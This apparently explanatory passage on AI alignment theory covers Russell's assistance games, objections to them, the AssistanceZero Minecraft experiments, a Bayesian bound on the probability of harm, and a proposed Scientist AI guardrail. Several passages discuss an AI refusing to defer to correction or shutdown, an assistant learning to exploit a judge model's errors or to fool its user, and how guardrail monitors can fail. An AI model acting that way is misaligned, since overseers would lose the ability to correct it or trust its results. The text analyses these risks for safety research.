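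But a theory here has to predict the data, so it must contain a correct model of the human as well as the correct values. The AI that watched Alice's lunches gave her true preference a positive prior, but its wrong model of temptation still made it almost certain that she preferred cake.

An AI may also fail to defer to Alice even if it gives the true account of her values a positive probability. Suppose it gives 80% to the account that she wants cake and 20% to the account that she means her resolutions. If both accounts predict equally well when she will press the switch, a press doesn't change these odds, so the AI gains nothing by letting her decide.

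Russell also considers a prior that leaves out the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1% different, in the sense that people would get at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had. He thinks this would still be far better than people could manage on their own. He is surely right, but his definition of the difference assumes that the loss is small, which is the point in dispute. An objective can have a tiny average error and still lead an AI to a worthless plan, so designers can't infer a 0.1% loss from a 0.1% error.

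Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule people can currently state would lead an AI to values far from human ones. He agrees with Russell that a rule for learning values could be much simpler than the values themselves, and that finding one would be real progress. But people would need to stop the AI only if the rule were imperfect, and an AI whose rule was missing even one line wouldn't let anyone add it.

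In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. The results on planners and misspecified models show that it could, even with unlimited data. They don't show how wrong a carefully built AI would be, and Yudkowsky doesn't prove that the error would be disastrous. Russell's argument is therefore sound for an AI whose model of people is right, but it doesn't protect against a wrong model.

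### Assistance games in practice

Alexander also reports the more practical objection that nobody knows how to build uncertainty about values into systems trained by deep learning. Russell replied that future AI might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program, as the game-playing system AlphaZero combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, extended AlphaZero in this way. Their assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games. One neural network predicts both the goal and the person's next action, and the assistant searches for moves that look good given those predictions.

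In tests with a simulated builder, the assistant placed 26% of the house, and the builder's actions fell from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert placed only about 3%. Real participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. The new assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

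The choice of human model mattered here too. A model close to the Boltzmann model completed 79% of a house in three minutes, whereas real players completed 25%. The model also predicted the players' individual actions very badly. The researchers got their best results from a model that imitated recorded players and also planned ahead, though they had recorded only five people.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because every goal was an arrangement of blocks and the designers knew the correct rule for scoring it. The assistant never faced a player whose wishes lay outside its prior. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with a second language model judging whether the assistant has completed a hidden task. That would reduce the incentive to fool the user, since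 the judge is given the real task, but the assistant might learn to exploit the judge's errors.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods by which a person and an assistant can learn to cooperate over many rounds. Their performance is compared with a benchmark of about 63% of what the best joint strategy would have earned. Their total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If they agree on a code beforehand, the total grows as about √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

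### Bounding the probability of harm

Another use for uncertainty is to decide which actions to block. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues use the theorem about the true theory to derive a limit on the real chance that a proposed action does harm. With probability at least 1 − δ,

real probability of harm ≤ M / (δ × prior of the true theory)

Here M is the largest product of a theory's posterior and the probability of harm that theory predicts. The limit holds at every step and for every action because the comparison includes the true theory, and its posterior has probably not fallen too far.

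Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, so the denominator is the product of the two, 0.0005. A theory with a posterior of 99% that predicts a one-in-ten-million chance of harm contributes only 0.0002 to the limit. But if another theory with a posterior of 0.1% predicts a 50% chance of harm, the limit rises to 1, and a system using it would have to block the action. Averaging over the theories would put the chance of harm at about 0.05%, so the rule is far more cautious than averaging. False alarms become rarer as data accumulate, provided the data can distinguish the theories. Designers also have to guess how small the true theory's prior might be.

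The theorem assumes that harm is already defined as an event that either happens or doesn't, and each theory has to supply its probability. Suppose one theory equates harm with what people report, and another with what actually happens to them. If people have always reported harm accurately, both theories fit the data. An AI then proposes to leave a village's pump broken and stage a photograph of running water. The first theory predicts no harm and the second predicts a great deal, so the rule blocks the plan without settling which theory is right. This is an advantage over maximising an average. But a theory on which every unfamiliar medicine is harmful can block a cure, and if no theory contains the right idea of harm, the guarantee applies to the wrong event.

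In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed building a system called Scientist AI around similar principles. It would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with calibrated probabilities. It could act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and rejecting the action if that chance was too high.

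Someone would still have to define harm, and the system would have to interpret the definition as intended. For deaths or a power failure, this is much easier than specifying everything people value, because designers need only list the outcomes to prevent, not rank all possible futures. It is harder for manipulation or a gradual loss of freedom, because people disagree about which cases qualify. The system would also need to report what it expects to happen to people, not what they would later believe had happened. The direct translator and the human simulator differ in the same way in the guarded diamond example, and giving the system no goals does not by itself ensure that training produces the translator.
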